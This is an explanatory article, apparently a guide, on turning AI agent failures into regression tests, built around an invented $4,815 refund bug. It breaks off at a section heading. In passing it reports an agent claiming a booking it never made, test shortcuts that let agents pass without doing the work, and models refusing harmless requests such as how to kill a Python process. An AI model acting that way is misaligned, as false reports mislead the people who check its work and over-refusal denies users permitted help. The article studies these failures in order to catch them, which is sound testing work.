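# Turning AI agent failures into regression tests and development feedback

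## What a regression test is when the program is an AI agent

Programmers have long used regression tests to check that working features still work and fixed bugs have not returned. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps, calling tools such as a search function or a payment system and reading what they return. Agents sometimes make mistakes when they issue refunds, edit code or send email. Developers can turn such a failure into a repeatable test and run it against every later version. They can also use what they learn from the failure to change the agent's instructions, its tools, the code around the model or the model itself.

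Regression testing an agent is hard mostly because the agent can do a task correctly one day and fail the same task the next, even though nobody has changed it.

### The practice in ordinary software

*Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation* (Yoo and Harman, 2010) describes regression testing as a way to gain confidence that changes do not harm what the software already does. Bender's *Testing Overview*, a chapter on how Google tests its software, gives a small example of a test that can serve this purpose. It has a calculator program subtract 5 from 2 and checks that the answer is −3. The test has a known input, an expected output, and a pass or fail result that needs no human judgement.

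Such a test is a regression test mostly because of its history. *Reading 3*, from an MIT OpenCourseWare programming course, tells students who find a bug to write a test with the input that triggered it before repairing anything. The test fails until the repair works, passes afterwards, and stays in the suite permanently. It is worth keeping because it has already caught one bug, and the same mistake is probably easy to make again.

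Bender reports that around 2005, at the worst point, engineers working on the web server behind Google Search had to roll back more than 80% of releases because of bugs that affected users. The technical lead then required tests with every code change and had them run continuously. Within a year, the number of emergency releases had halved. This is a before-and-after comparison from one team, but the drop is harder to attribute to other causes because the number of changes was rising at the time.

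### The parts of an agent, and an invented failure

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's AI support agent to refund order number 4815, for which she paid $62. The agent mistakenly uses the order number as the amount and refunds her $4,815.

The invented shop's developers send the same request through the agent 60 more times, and 6 runs end in the same absurd refund. The price lookup tool returns an error in 12 of the 60 runs, including all 6 with the wrong refund. So the wrong refund requires a failed lookup, which happens in one run in five. When the lookup fails, the model mistakes the order number for an amount about half the time. Otherwise, it retries the lookup or passes the case to a person. One fifth times one half gives the one in ten rate that the developers observed.

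The mistake is less contrived than it looks. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) introduces a benchmark of six agent failures, including one where the agent uses the order's identifier as the refund amount.

The *scaffold* is everything around the model that makes it an agent: the system prompt (the developers' standing instructions), the tool definitions, the control code, and the code that decides what the model reads at each step. Some authors use "harness" for much the same thing. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent as a model paired with a scaffold. That pair is the right unit to test, because a fault in either part can cause the invented $4,815 refund.

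A *trace* is the full record of one run. For the bad refund, it would contain, in order, the customer's message, the failed lookup, what the model wrote next, and the call that paid out the money. A *trial* is one attempt by the agent at one test case, so the developers in the invented example ran 60 trials. The *test environment* consists of the databases, files, services and simulated users that the agent acts on during a trial.

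A *grader* is the code, model or person that decides whether a trial passed. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, describes a refund task with four graders. One is a language model that uses a written rubric to judge, among other things, whether the agent showed empathy. Another checks the records for a resolved ticket and a processed refund. A third checks the tool calls, including whether the refund was at most 100, and the last enforces a limit of ten turns. The guide distinguishes what an agent writes from what it has done. For example, a flight-booking agent may announce a booking when the database contains no reservation. For the invented shop, the essential grader is a line of code that compares the refund in the payments database with the price the customer paid. The guide's cap of 100 would have caught the $4,815 refund, but it would have missed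 a $97 refund on order number 97.

### What the calculator test takes for granted

The subtraction test works because the calculator gives the same answer every time. This consistency is also why MIT OpenCourseWare warns students against random or statistical testing. Software bugs tend to appear abruptly and always in the same way, without the gradual variation of a machine part wearing out.

An agent's results vary between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two scaffolds on 500 software-repair tasks, ten times at each of two settings, for a total of 60,000 runs. The same unchanged agent's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of its ten runs they looked at. Scores varied even at temperature 0, which in theory makes a model always choose its most likely next token. Developers increasingly can't choose that setting. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists GPT-6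 Astra, released in September 2026, as not accepting a custom temperature, and Anthropic removed the parameter from the October 2026 version of its API, according to its *Model deprecations*.

A regression test is a single test, and single tests vary much more between runs than averages do. *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, ran one configuration five times with a mid-range model chosen to expose variation. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100, but 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others. Of the rest, 15 passed all five times and one failed all five times. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found similar variation in whether the agent finishes at all, with 42% of configurations completing their task in some repeated runs and not in others.

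Programmers call a test *flaky* when it both passes and fails on unchanged code, and they usually treat this as a fault in the test. Bender explains that Google tries to prevent flakiness by requiring "small" tests to run in a single process with no disk or network access, and by barring "medium" tests from contacting another machine. A live test of an agent whose model runs on a provider's servers breaks both rules, so it falls into the "large" class, which Google's engineers find the slowest and least predictable. For an agent, though, the flakiness can be the bug the developers are looking for. The invented support agent has a one-in-ten chance of issuing a wrong refund even though its refund function isn't broken, so the test needs to measure a failure rate, and a single pass or fail is a poor estimate of that rate.

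The calculator test also relies on having one right answer, but an agent can respond to the same request in different and equally acceptable ways. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) discusses this as the test oracle problem, the difficulty of deciding whether an observed behaviour is correct. In the invented shop, a good run might refund $62 straight away, retry the lookup first, or hand the case to a person, and the polite wording could vary each time. A test that demanded one exact sequence of tool calls would fail most of these runs. Developers can even fail an answer better than the one they had in mind. Anthropic's guide describes a flight-booking problem that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

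An agent can also change the systems it acts on, unlike a program that subtracts 5 from 2. After the bad refund, order 4815 is already refunded, so a rerun against the invented shop's live systems would start from a different situation and might pay out real money again. Chawla and Koul list changed external state among the reasons why simply rerunning an agent rarely reproduces an incident. The developers therefore need a test environment that they can reset to the state before the mistake.

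Last, the calculator's code changes only when a programmer changes it, but a model rented from a provider can change without any action by the developer. OpenAI regularly points the name "chat-latest" at a new model, most recently on 24 November 2026, and recommends other models for production use. Choosing a fixed model name reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. On 25 September OpenAI repaired a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, kept the same model names, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the weights behind a model's name stay fixed, but adds that changes to the serving infrastructure occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Providers also retire fixed models. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic gave notice that Claude Opus 4.5 would stop answering requests on 22 January 2027,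 which gives developers 60 days to replace it in their agents.

Changing the scaffold can make an agent worse even when the model stays the same. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, asking for short text between tool calls and final responses of at most 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. After users complained that quality had dropped, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. The earlier tests had not covered what the new line broke, but one of the broader evaluations showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the line four days after shipping it.

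### Capability evaluations and regression evaluations

Anthropic's guide defines an evaluation as a test for an AI system, consisting of an input and logic that grades the output. It distinguishes capability evaluations from regression evaluations. A capability evaluation measures what the agent can do. It should start with a low pass rate on tasks the agent struggles with, because a test can't show improvement if the agent already passes every task. A regression evaluation checks whether the agent still handles the tasks it used to handle. Its pass rate should be close to 100%, and a decline is a sign that something has broken.

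Tasks move from capability evaluation to regression testing as agents get better. The guide's word for this is "graduate." Once a launched and tuned agent passes a capability evaluation at a high rate, developers stop using the evaluation to look for progress and run it continuously to catch backsliding. The tasks themselves need not change. This can happen quickly. According to the guide, models went from solving 40% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues for agents to repair, to more than 80% in a single year, which left little room to measure further progress.

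A test made from an incident can usually join the regression suite as soon as the repair works. Nobody at the invented shop doubted that the agent could issue refunds, since it got 54 out of 60 right. That 90% success rate would suggest near mastery on a capability evaluation, but it is far too low for a refund tool, because the chance that ten such requests in a row all go well is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Anthropic's guide recommends starting a suite with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and suggests looking for them in the bug tracker and the support queue.

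However, a pass rate "close to 100%" makes it hard to decide how many failures should block a change. In course material on running evaluations continuously, Anthropic shows a suite that blocks a change unless every evaluation passes, and notes that a suite of 20 to 50 evaluations may set a lower threshold. If 50 independent tests each pass 98% of the time, all 50 pass together only about 36% of the time, so requiring every test to pass would block most harmless changes. But if only 95% of tests had to pass, the invented refund test could fail every night without blocking anything. Tests for errors that cost money need their own threshold and more than one trial.

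### From complaint to kept test

For the invented shop, the process starts with a complaint or an accountant noticing the missing $4,815. Huo and colleagues recommend matching each user's report to the trace of the run and the state of the environment at the time, then passing serious reports to the developers with the trace attached. The trace shows the failed lookup followed by the bad payment, but not how often this happens. To find out, the developers reproduce the conditions in a copy of the shop's systems and run their 60 trials.

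Next the developers write the test. It contains the customer's request, an order numbered 4815 with a price of $62, a lookup tool that always fails, and the grader that compares the refund with the price. Forcing the lookup to fail raises the error rate from one in ten to one in two, which makes the bug much easier to see. The developers run the test on the agent before repairing it, because a test that the faulty version always passes is useless.

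They might then add a sentence to the system prompt about failed lookups, make the tool return a clearer error, or write scaffold code that blocks any refund larger than the payment. If they control the model, they might train it on cases like this one. When they retest, one clean trial is very weak evidence that the repair worked, because the unrepaired agent also passes half the time. They also rerun the rest of the suite, in case the repaired agent now refuses all refunds.

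After that they keep the test. In Anthropic's course material, the team that owned an incident writes an evaluation for it, which stays in the suite and runs on a schedule and whenever somebody changes the agent's configuration. In its worked example, an insurer's coding agent has an instruction not to log the contents of responses. Somebody trimming the instruction file to keep it under a page deletes that line, which looks redundant because other safeguards cover personal data. On the next run the agent writes code that logs a customer's name and phone number, one of five checks fails, and the line goes back in before the change takes effect. The same could happen at the invented shop, where a new developer may delete an odd sentence about failed price lookups a year later without knowing that it once made a difference of $4,753.

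## Turning an observed failure into a test case

The developers of the invented support agent have a trace of the $4,815 refund, and they know that the mistake recurs in about one run in ten. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent test as an environment, an instruction, a checker and a reference solution (a known way to pass). The developers have to derive all four from the incident, but first they need to know what went wrong and whether it is worth a test.

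### Finding out whose mistake it was

In the case of the invented refund, the failed price lookup is a fault in the shop's systems that should be repaired. Paying out anyway is the agent's mistake, because an employee who couldn't find a price would not make one up.

An agent's mistakes are easy to confuse with failures in the systems around it. *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, an article by Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI, reports a talk by the Anthropic engineer Marius Buleandra. The article warns against giving a timeout, an expired credential, out-of-date data and a bad decision by the agent the same failure label, because the score then mixes the agent's quality with the reliability of everything around it.

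Sometimes an agent fails because the request was flawed. To check for this, Anthropic suggests asking whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a trial, and whether they could pass the task themselves. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, found some that asked for a script without saying where to save it. The tests checked only one location, so an agent could follow the instructions and still fail.

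Reading the trace is a less reliable way to find the agent's mistake than it seems. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) inserted a faulty step into recorded runs and asked a language model to find it. The model named that step or one next to it only 57.3% of the time. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) restarted two coding agents from points along their failed runs to estimate the chance of success from each step. When four leading models labelled the first mistake, 66% of their labels marked a step where the chance of success did not drop. A step can be a real mistake without causing the failure, because agents often recover.

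A diagnosis is worth checking by changing the suspected cause and running the agent again. Wang and colleagues give their system a tool that does this by removing or replacing one step of a recorded run and replaying the rest. In the invented shop example, the 60 trials already serve as the check, because the wrong refund happened only after a failed lookup.

### Which failures deserve a test

Anthropic advises ranking failures by their impact on users. One rough way is to multiply how often a failure happens by how much it costs. The invented refund is $4,753 too large and happens in a tenth of runs, so it costs about $475 on average per request of this kind. Forgetting to thank the customer in half of replies would be five times as common but would hardly matter. A very harmful failure, such as deleting the customer database, deserves a test after one occurrence.

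Complaints are a poor guide to how often a failure occurs, because a customer who asks for $62 and receives $4,815 may well not report it. Arize recommends using a small, cheap model to go through unread traces, group similar ones and pick out those that resemble known incidents.

Some failures are also specific to one task. Huang and colleagues took 119 proposed explanations of failures and built new tasks that kept the suspected trigger but changed other details, such as the subject or the data. In 48 cases, the agent never repeated the mistake. Only 20 cases had at least three new tasks and a repeat of the mistake in at least two thirds of them. In most of the rest, the mistake recurred less consistently or there were too few new tasks to judge. A one-off failure can still be worth a test if it did serious damage, but that test shouldn't replace one for a failure that keeps recurring.

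Anthropic suggests starting a test suite with 20 to 50 tasks from real failures, because changes to an agent early in development tend to have large effects, which show up even in a small sample. A mature agent improves in smaller steps, so it may need more and harder tasks. Teams that wait until they have hundreds of tasks end up having to infer their success criteria from a live system.

### Cutting the case down

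Before changing anything, the developers save the whole case: the customer's messages, the relevant database records, what each tool returned, the system prompt, the tool definitions, the scaffold code, and the exact model name and settings. Restoring all of this later is a separate problem.

Most of the input in a failed run probably has nothing to do with the failure. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) introduced *delta debugging*, an automatic way to find the part that does. Its best-known example is a crash in the Mozilla web browser that originally took 95 user actions on a page with 896 lines of HTML. Delta debugging cut this to 3 actions and one line of HTML, using 139 test runs and 35 minutes on a 500 MHz computer.

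Suppose the invented refund case has eight parts that the developers could remove:

1. a greeting
2. a complaint about late delivery
3. the refund request with the order number
4. the customer's loyalty status
5. an older order
6. the failing lookup
7. a discount code
8. a long returns policy

Suppose also, for now, that the agent makes the mistake every time parts 3 and 6 are both present, and never otherwise.

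The algorithm first runs each half alone. Neither half produces the wrong refund, because each contains only one of the two necessary parts. Running each quarter alone doesn't produce it either, so the algorithm next leaves out one quarter at a time. The agent still refunds $4,815 without parts 1 and 2, so the algorithm removes them permanently. It removes parts 7 and 8 for the same reason. It then works on single parts and removes 4 and 5, which leaves the refund request and the failing lookup after 16 different tests.

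Delta debugging produces a *1-minimal* test case, meaning that the failure disappears if you remove any single remaining part. It may not be the smallest possible case, since the failure could still occur after removing two or more parts together. To be sure of finding the smallest case, you'd have to try all 2ⁿ combinations of the n original parts. Delta debugging needs at most n² + 3n tests, and only about 2 log₂ n if a single part causes the failure on its own.

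The reduced case must produce the same failure as the original. Zeller and Hildebrandt fed random characters to a text formatter until it crashed. When they accepted any crash, one input shrank from 1,000 characters to 2. When they required the program to crash at the same place in its code, 60 characters remained, so the two-character input had triggered a different bug. In the invented shop example, the script that shortens the case should therefore check for a refund of exactly $4,815. If it accepted any unsuccessful run, it might end up with a customer message too short to show what she wanted. Zeller and Hildebrandt also allow a third outcome, "unresolved", which suits a trial where the model's provider was down.

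Delta debugging also works on language. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find out why models refuse harmless requests. In one example, a model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process. Delta debugging isolates the word "kill", and the model answers when "terminate" replaces it. For agents, Wang and colleagues rerun subsets of the steps in a failed run to find a small set that still produces the same error. This reduced the median failed run from 129 steps to 8.

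### When every cut needs many runs

Delta debugging assumes that a case either always fails or never does, but the invented agent gets the refund right half the time even when the lookup fails. If the script ran each reduced case only once, the refund would be correct half the time after it removed something irrelevant, and the script would wrongly keep that part as important. It could also discard something important if the reduced case rarely fails but happens to fail on that run.

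*Minimizing GUI Event Traces* (Clapp, Bastani and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to shorten a series of taps in an Android app even when the same taps don't always have the same effect. One food delivery app, for example, asked for the user's address on about half of its fresh launches, which changed what the taps did. The method ran each shortened series 20 times and accepted it if it reached the intended screen at least 18 times. On average, the final series were less than 2% of their original length.

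Even with 20 runs per decision, errors build up over many decisions. Clapp and colleagues calculated that a series that passed their check had a better than 95% chance of working at least 85% of the time. Over 20 such decisions, the guaranteed chance that all of them are right falls to 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Clapp and colleagues therefore ran one more independent check on the final result, which takes little extra work and is worth copying.

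The invented shop couldn't use the 18-out-of-20 rule, because its unreduced case, with the lookup forced to fail, produces the wrong refund in only half of runs and would pass about once in 5,000 attempts. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) instead compares each reduced case with the original. It runs each 30 times and accepts the reduced case if the original's odds of failing are at most 1.68 times the reduced case's and the failures look alike. If the invented original failed 15 times out of 30, a reduced case would need at least 12 failures. A reduced case exactly as prone to the mistake as the original would still be rejected about one time in ten.

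Running sixteen reduced cases 30 times each takes 480 runs of the agent. Valle and colleagues save time by running a reduced case once and continuing to reduce it if it fails. If it passes, they do the full 30 runs. They repeat the 30 runs before accepting the final result, and go back to an earlier version if the check doesn't confirm the failure. They tested this on a lift controller, a small rover and a robot arm, so the savings may differ for language agents. They also found that the reduced cases often failed more reliably than the originals. In the invented shop, forcing the lookup to fail makes the failure more reliable in the same way.

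In the refund example, a developer could have guessed the answer from the 60 trials without the algorithm. The algorithm is worth using on long runs where nobody has a good guess. Either way, it makes sense to keep the full version of the test case too, since a fix that works on a two-line request might not work at the end of a long conversation.

### Choosing a grader

A grader can check what the agent wrote, what it did, or the state in which it left the system. The result can depend on which of these it checks. In the case of the invented refund, the agent might write "Your $62 refund is on its way" after paying out $4,815. A grader that searches the reply for "$62" would pass it, while one that checks the payments database would find the wrong amount.

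Checking the final state isn't always enough either. An agent could refund the right amount to someone who isn't the customer, which is presumably why the sample refund task in Anthropic's guide also requires a call to the identity verification tool. And if the invented shop fixes its problem with scaffold code that blocks oversized refunds, the database will look fine even if the model still tries to pay $4,815 half the time. Only a check on the attempted call would show this. But while checking for particular calls can help, Anthropic warns against requiring them in a fixed sequence.

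All these checks can be ordinary code, which is fast, cheap and gives the same verdict every time. Anthropic recommends code wherever it is sufficient. Code can't assess some things, such as whether the agent honestly explained what had happened, so developers can use another language model as the judge. A model judge can handle varied wording, but it costs more, its verdicts can vary, and developers have to compare them with human verdicts before trusting them. Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each criterion and allowing it to answer "Unknown". Arize adds that a judge should cite the passage behind its verdict, and that developers should record which judge model and prompt they used, because a new judge can make an unchanged agent look better or worse. Human graders remain the standard for checking both code and model judges, but they are too slow and expensive to grade every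 trial.

### Graders that misled

Graders have bugs like any other program. One kind of error is a test that doesn't allow for a better answer, as with the flight-booking loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found. The same model at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. A researcher at Anthropic found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others were impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after these findings led to repairs and the model was given a less restrictive scaffold. The new scaffold accounts for some of the increase.

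METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, found tasks that told agents to reach a certain score but had a grader that required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it.

A faulty test can also make an agent look better than it is. Buleandra, the Anthropic engineer, was comparing two models on data analysis and found that the newer one scored nine points higher. He was about to send the result to Anthropic's research team when he opened the transcripts. The newer model tended to add LIMIT clauses to its database queries, which cap the number of rows returned. This was reasonable, but it happened to avoid a defect in the evaluation software. Once Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the gain disappeared, Arize reports. The scores reflected a real difference in the models' behavior, but the reason would have been very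 hard to guess without reading the transcripts.

Such defects were common when Huang and colleagues built tests automatically. In 1,451 rounds, they rejected 349 candidates because the reference solution failed or because an agent that did nothing passed. A reviewing model then rejected another 638 that had survived this check. The most common problem, in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. In 323 rounds the checker didn't evaluate the requested outcome, and in 255 it imposed a requirement that the instructions never mentioned. Language models both wrote and reviewed these tests, so the numbers may not transfer to tests that people write carefully. Still, running a test on one good solution isn't enough to show that the test works.

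### Checking the test before trusting it

The reference solution comes first, and it can be a short script that calls the tools in a sensible order. If it passes, the task is possible and the grader accepts at least one right answer. According to Anthropic, a task that a frontier model never passes in many trials is usually broken.

Next, the developers run the test on an agent that does nothing. The invented shop's developers first planned a grader that compares the refund with the price. If the grader only checks for a refund of the wrong amount, an agent that ignores the customer always passes. The grader must therefore also check that the customer has either the right refund or a place in the queue for human staff.

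The developers then run the test on the old version of the agent, which should fail at about the rate they already know. If they expect it to fail half the time when the lookup fails, 20 failures in 40 trials would match. If it never fails, the test doesn't reproduce the bug. They should also run the grader on other correct runs, such as one that retries the lookup three times before handing over, to check that it passes them.

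A further check is to break the repair on purpose and see whether the test fails. Chawla and Koul did this with tests made from six recorded failures. The tests failed on every version without the repair, passed on the repaired version and on harmless edits, and failed on deliberately broken versions of the repair.

Even a test that passes all these checks can make an agent worse if used alone. The easiest way to pass the refund test is to hand every refund to a person, which would make the agent useless. So each test needs an opposite case, where the behaviour the repair discourages is correct. Anthropic learned this with web search in its Claude app. It wrote cases where the model should search, such as a question about the weather, and cases where it should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests.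 XSTest, a set of prompts that Zhou and colleagues describe, similarly tests refusals with 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones, so a model can't do well by answering everything or refusing everything.

The invented shop needs two opposite cases, in which the agent must refund $62. In the first, the lookup works and the agent must issue the refund without involving a person. In the second, order number 62 really did cost $62. This case catches a clumsy repair that blocks any refund equal to the order number.

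### The refund test written out

Here is the complete specification for the invented shop.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Origin | Refund of $4,815 on an order that cost $62; seen in 6 of 60 trials, always after a failed price lookup |
| Starting state | Order 4815 exists, paid in full at $62, with no earlier refund; the queue for human staff is empty |
| Input | "Please refund my order, number 4815." |
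| Tools | Price lookup (always returns the recorded error), refund, handover to a person, message to the customer |
| Saved versions | Model name and settings, system prompt, tool definitions and scaffold code from the day of the incident |
| Pass | The payments database shows either one refund of exactly $62, or no refund and a case in the queue for human staff |
| Fail | Anything else, including no action within 15 turns |
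| Unresolved | The model's provider or the test environment breaks down; repeat the trial |
| Also record | Every attempted refund of another amount, even if the scaffold blocks it |
| Model judge | Does the last message tell the customer truthfully what happened? Yes, no or unknown; reported separately |
| Reference solution | Look up the price, retry once, hand the case to a person and tell the customer |
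| Must fail | An agent that does nothing; a script that refunds $4,815 |
| Old version | Wrong refund in 20 of 40 trials |
| Opposite cases | Same request with a working lookup: refund $62, no handover. Order number 62, price $62, working lookup: refund $62, no handover |

The pass condition allows a $62 refund even though the lookup never works, because a later version of the agent may have another way to find the price. It excludes the judge's verdict so that a disagreement about wording can't hide a wrong payment or be mistaken for one. The developers should also set aside a few variants with other order numbers and prices, and not use them while making the repair.

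## Why agent failures are hard to reproduce, and how test conditions are rebuilt

Suppose a colleague at the invented shop reruns the refund test two months later on the same unrepaired agent. The test used to fail in 20 of 40 trials, and now it passes all 40 because the order in it has become too old. The shop only refunds orders less than 30 days old, and the test environment uses today's date, so the agent now hands every case to a person. The bug can still affect customers with recent orders.

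Huo and colleagues point out that developers may be unable to tell whether a failure comes from a real defect, chance in the model's sampling, a condition in the environment, or several of these at once, and an unexpected pass is just as ambiguous.

### Random sampling

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software, which runs the model and answers requests, uses those probabilities to pick one at random. The random numbers usually come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a *seed*. In principle, developers could save the seed and get the same choices again.

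Hosted models rarely allow this. OpenAI has deprecated the seed setting in its Chat Completions interface, and where the setting still works, the company promises only a "best effort". Many new models have also dropped the temperature setting, which is easy to miss. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores the setting, so an old test that sets temperature to 0 could keep running without an error even though the setting has no effect.

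Logs can list settings that were never sent to the model. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents on made-up financial tasks. The logs for Anthropic's models listed a temperature of 0, but the requests had left the temperature out, so the models used the provider's default. Developers should save the request that the scaffold actually sent, since the settings file may not match it.

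### Why temperature zero isn't enough

Even when a model allows temperature 0, that setting doesn't guarantee the same answer to the same question. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to five models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Mixtral. They ran each set ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. On some sets, the best run scored 5 to 15 percentage points higher than the worst. In the most extreme case, Mixtral answered 75% of college mathematics questions correctly at least once, but only 3% correctly all ten times. GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for half of these questions, but its full text was never identical across all ten. Longer answers tended to vary more, so failures may be harder to reproduce in agents that write a lot.

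With coding agents, Bjarnason and colleagues found that the spread between repeated runs never shrank at temperature 0 and sometimes grew.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, while subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip gives exactly the same result every time. A common explanation for why a model's output varies between runs is therefore mostly wrong. It held that the chip's many cores finish in an unpredictable order and so add numbers in an unpredictable order.

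The order of addition depends instead on how many requests the server handles at once. The server groups requests from different customers into a batch, and its low-level programs split up the additions differently for large and small batches. The invented shop's request can therefore produce slightly different numbers at noon than at 3 a.m. This usually has no visible effect. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and everything after that token may then change.

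Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company switched to programs that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. Atil and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because a small Llama model gave the same output every time when they ran it on their own hardware without the usual speed optimisations.

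Developers who run their own models can now use this fix, although it makes the model slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test on a smaller model, the run took 42 seconds with the fix instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, an open-source serving program. As of late 2026, the repeatable mode is still off by default in SGLang and its rival vLLM. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as beta and lists the models and chips that support it.

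SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* also explains how to make sampling repeatable at higher temperatures by giving each request its own seed. If the invented shop ran an open model, its developers could run 60 trials with 60 different seeds to see how the agent's behaviour varies, then reproduce any single failure by reusing its seed. But none of this helps with a model that runs on another company's servers. It also works only if the model receives exactly the same input, and much of an agent's input comes from tools.

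### What else changes between runs

The model behind a name can change, as happened to two of OpenAI's models with its image repair in September 2026. *PromptResponse* (2026) recounts an often-cited older case, in which Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. Some of OpenAI's interfaces return a "system fingerprint" with each answer, which identifies the combination of model weights, infrastructure and settings that produced it. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* warns that infrastructure updates may change the fingerprint a few times a year. Saving it with each trace adds almost no overhead, and a changed fingerprint is a reason to rerun the old version of the agent before attributing a difference in results to a code change.

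A provider that hosts both the model and the scaffold can change either one. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI changed a default in its hosted agent service so that compaction, which shortens a long conversation history, runs in the background. An agent that used the service before and after that date might have read different versions of its history at the same step, even if its developers had changed nothing.

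Tools also make failures hard to reproduce, because prices change, website buttons move, and search engines return new pages. In the invented example, the price lookup fails in one run in five, which adds variation that has nothing to do with the model.

A failure can depend on timing when an agent does several things at once. OpenAI's Chat Completions interface lets a model call several tools in parallel by default, and since September 2026 GPT-6 Astra can keep working while it waits for a tool. If the invented agent asked for the price and the returns policy together, it might decide on the refund before or after the lookup error arrived. OpenAI also returns an error when an API customer's traffic rises too quickly, so starting 60 test trials at the same moment may cause failures that the agent's own customers would never see.

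Some causes don't appear in the trace, such as the date in the opening example, login tokens (the temporary keys that prove a user has signed in), and the position of a random-number generator in its sequence. Developers tend to notice this kind of *hidden state* only when two apparently identical runs behave differently.

### Small differences over many steps

Suppose each step of a run has a 98% chance of coming out the same way when repeated, and that the steps are independent. A 5-step run then has a 0.98⁵, or about 90%, chance of repeating exactly, while a 50-step run has a 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, chance. For a 50-step run to have a 90% chance, each step would need about a 99.8% chance of repeating.

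In practice, an agent's steps aren't independent, because a change in one step changes what the agent reads next. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on real business software. On an expense reimbursement task, the same Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, and a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. *SaaS-Bench* attributes this to small random differences in early decisions, such as which application to open first or whether to retry a failed operation, which lead to completely different runs. Scores varied most on tasks that involved several applications, which require more such decisions.

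A third model, Doubao, scored 0.10 in all three runs, which *SaaS-Bench* takes as a sign of consistent failure. Three runs are weak evidence for that, because an agent that fails 70% of the time would still fail all three about a third of the time.

Two runs can differ in many steps and still end the same way. In one of Khatchadourian's tasks, an agent must repair a faulty data record, pass it to a person, or quarantine it. Claude Sonnet 4 worked through 50 such records three times each. It reached the same decision all three times on 84% of them, but used the same tools in the same order on only 26%.

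Whether such a difference matters depends on the case. For a record with a negative trade price, the recorded decision was "quarantine" all three times, but only the first run called the tool that alerts a person. Even the 84% may be too high, because the software recorded "quarantine" whenever it couldn't find a valid decision in the agent's answer, and the logs don't show when this happened. In three cases from a different task, the open model GPT-OSS called the same tools in the same order every time but still reached different decisions.

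The number of repeats also affects such figures. Khatchadourian gives the example of a system that returns one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three independent runs all agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%. Eight runs of the same system all agree only 43% of the time. Comparing two versions of an agent on this measure therefore makes sense only if both ran the same number of times.

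### Live reruns and controlled reruns

Khatchadourian distinguishes two ways of repeating a run. In a *live rerun*, the agent calls its real tools again, so a different result may come from the agent or from the tools. In a *controlled rerun*, the developers freeze the environment or fix a rule for how the tools respond, so the agent is the main thing that can vary.

If the invented shop has since repaired its price lookup, a live rerun will probably end in a correct refund. The developers can then infer that a customer who asks today is likely to be fine, but not what the agent will do the next time the lookup breaks. They need a controlled rerun, in which the lookup always fails, to test that.

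A list of recorded tool responses isn't enough for a controlled rerun, because a changed agent may make a call that wasn't in the original run. Suppose the hypothetical agent now starts by looking up the customer's profile, which it never did before. If the test returned the next response on its list, the agent would get a price error instead of a profile. Khatchadourian therefore recommends an explicit rule for calls that have no recorded response. The test could stop and mark the trial as unresolved, or it could work out a response from a simulated database. Replay systems differ in how they match old responses to new calls.

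### Ways to rebuild the environment

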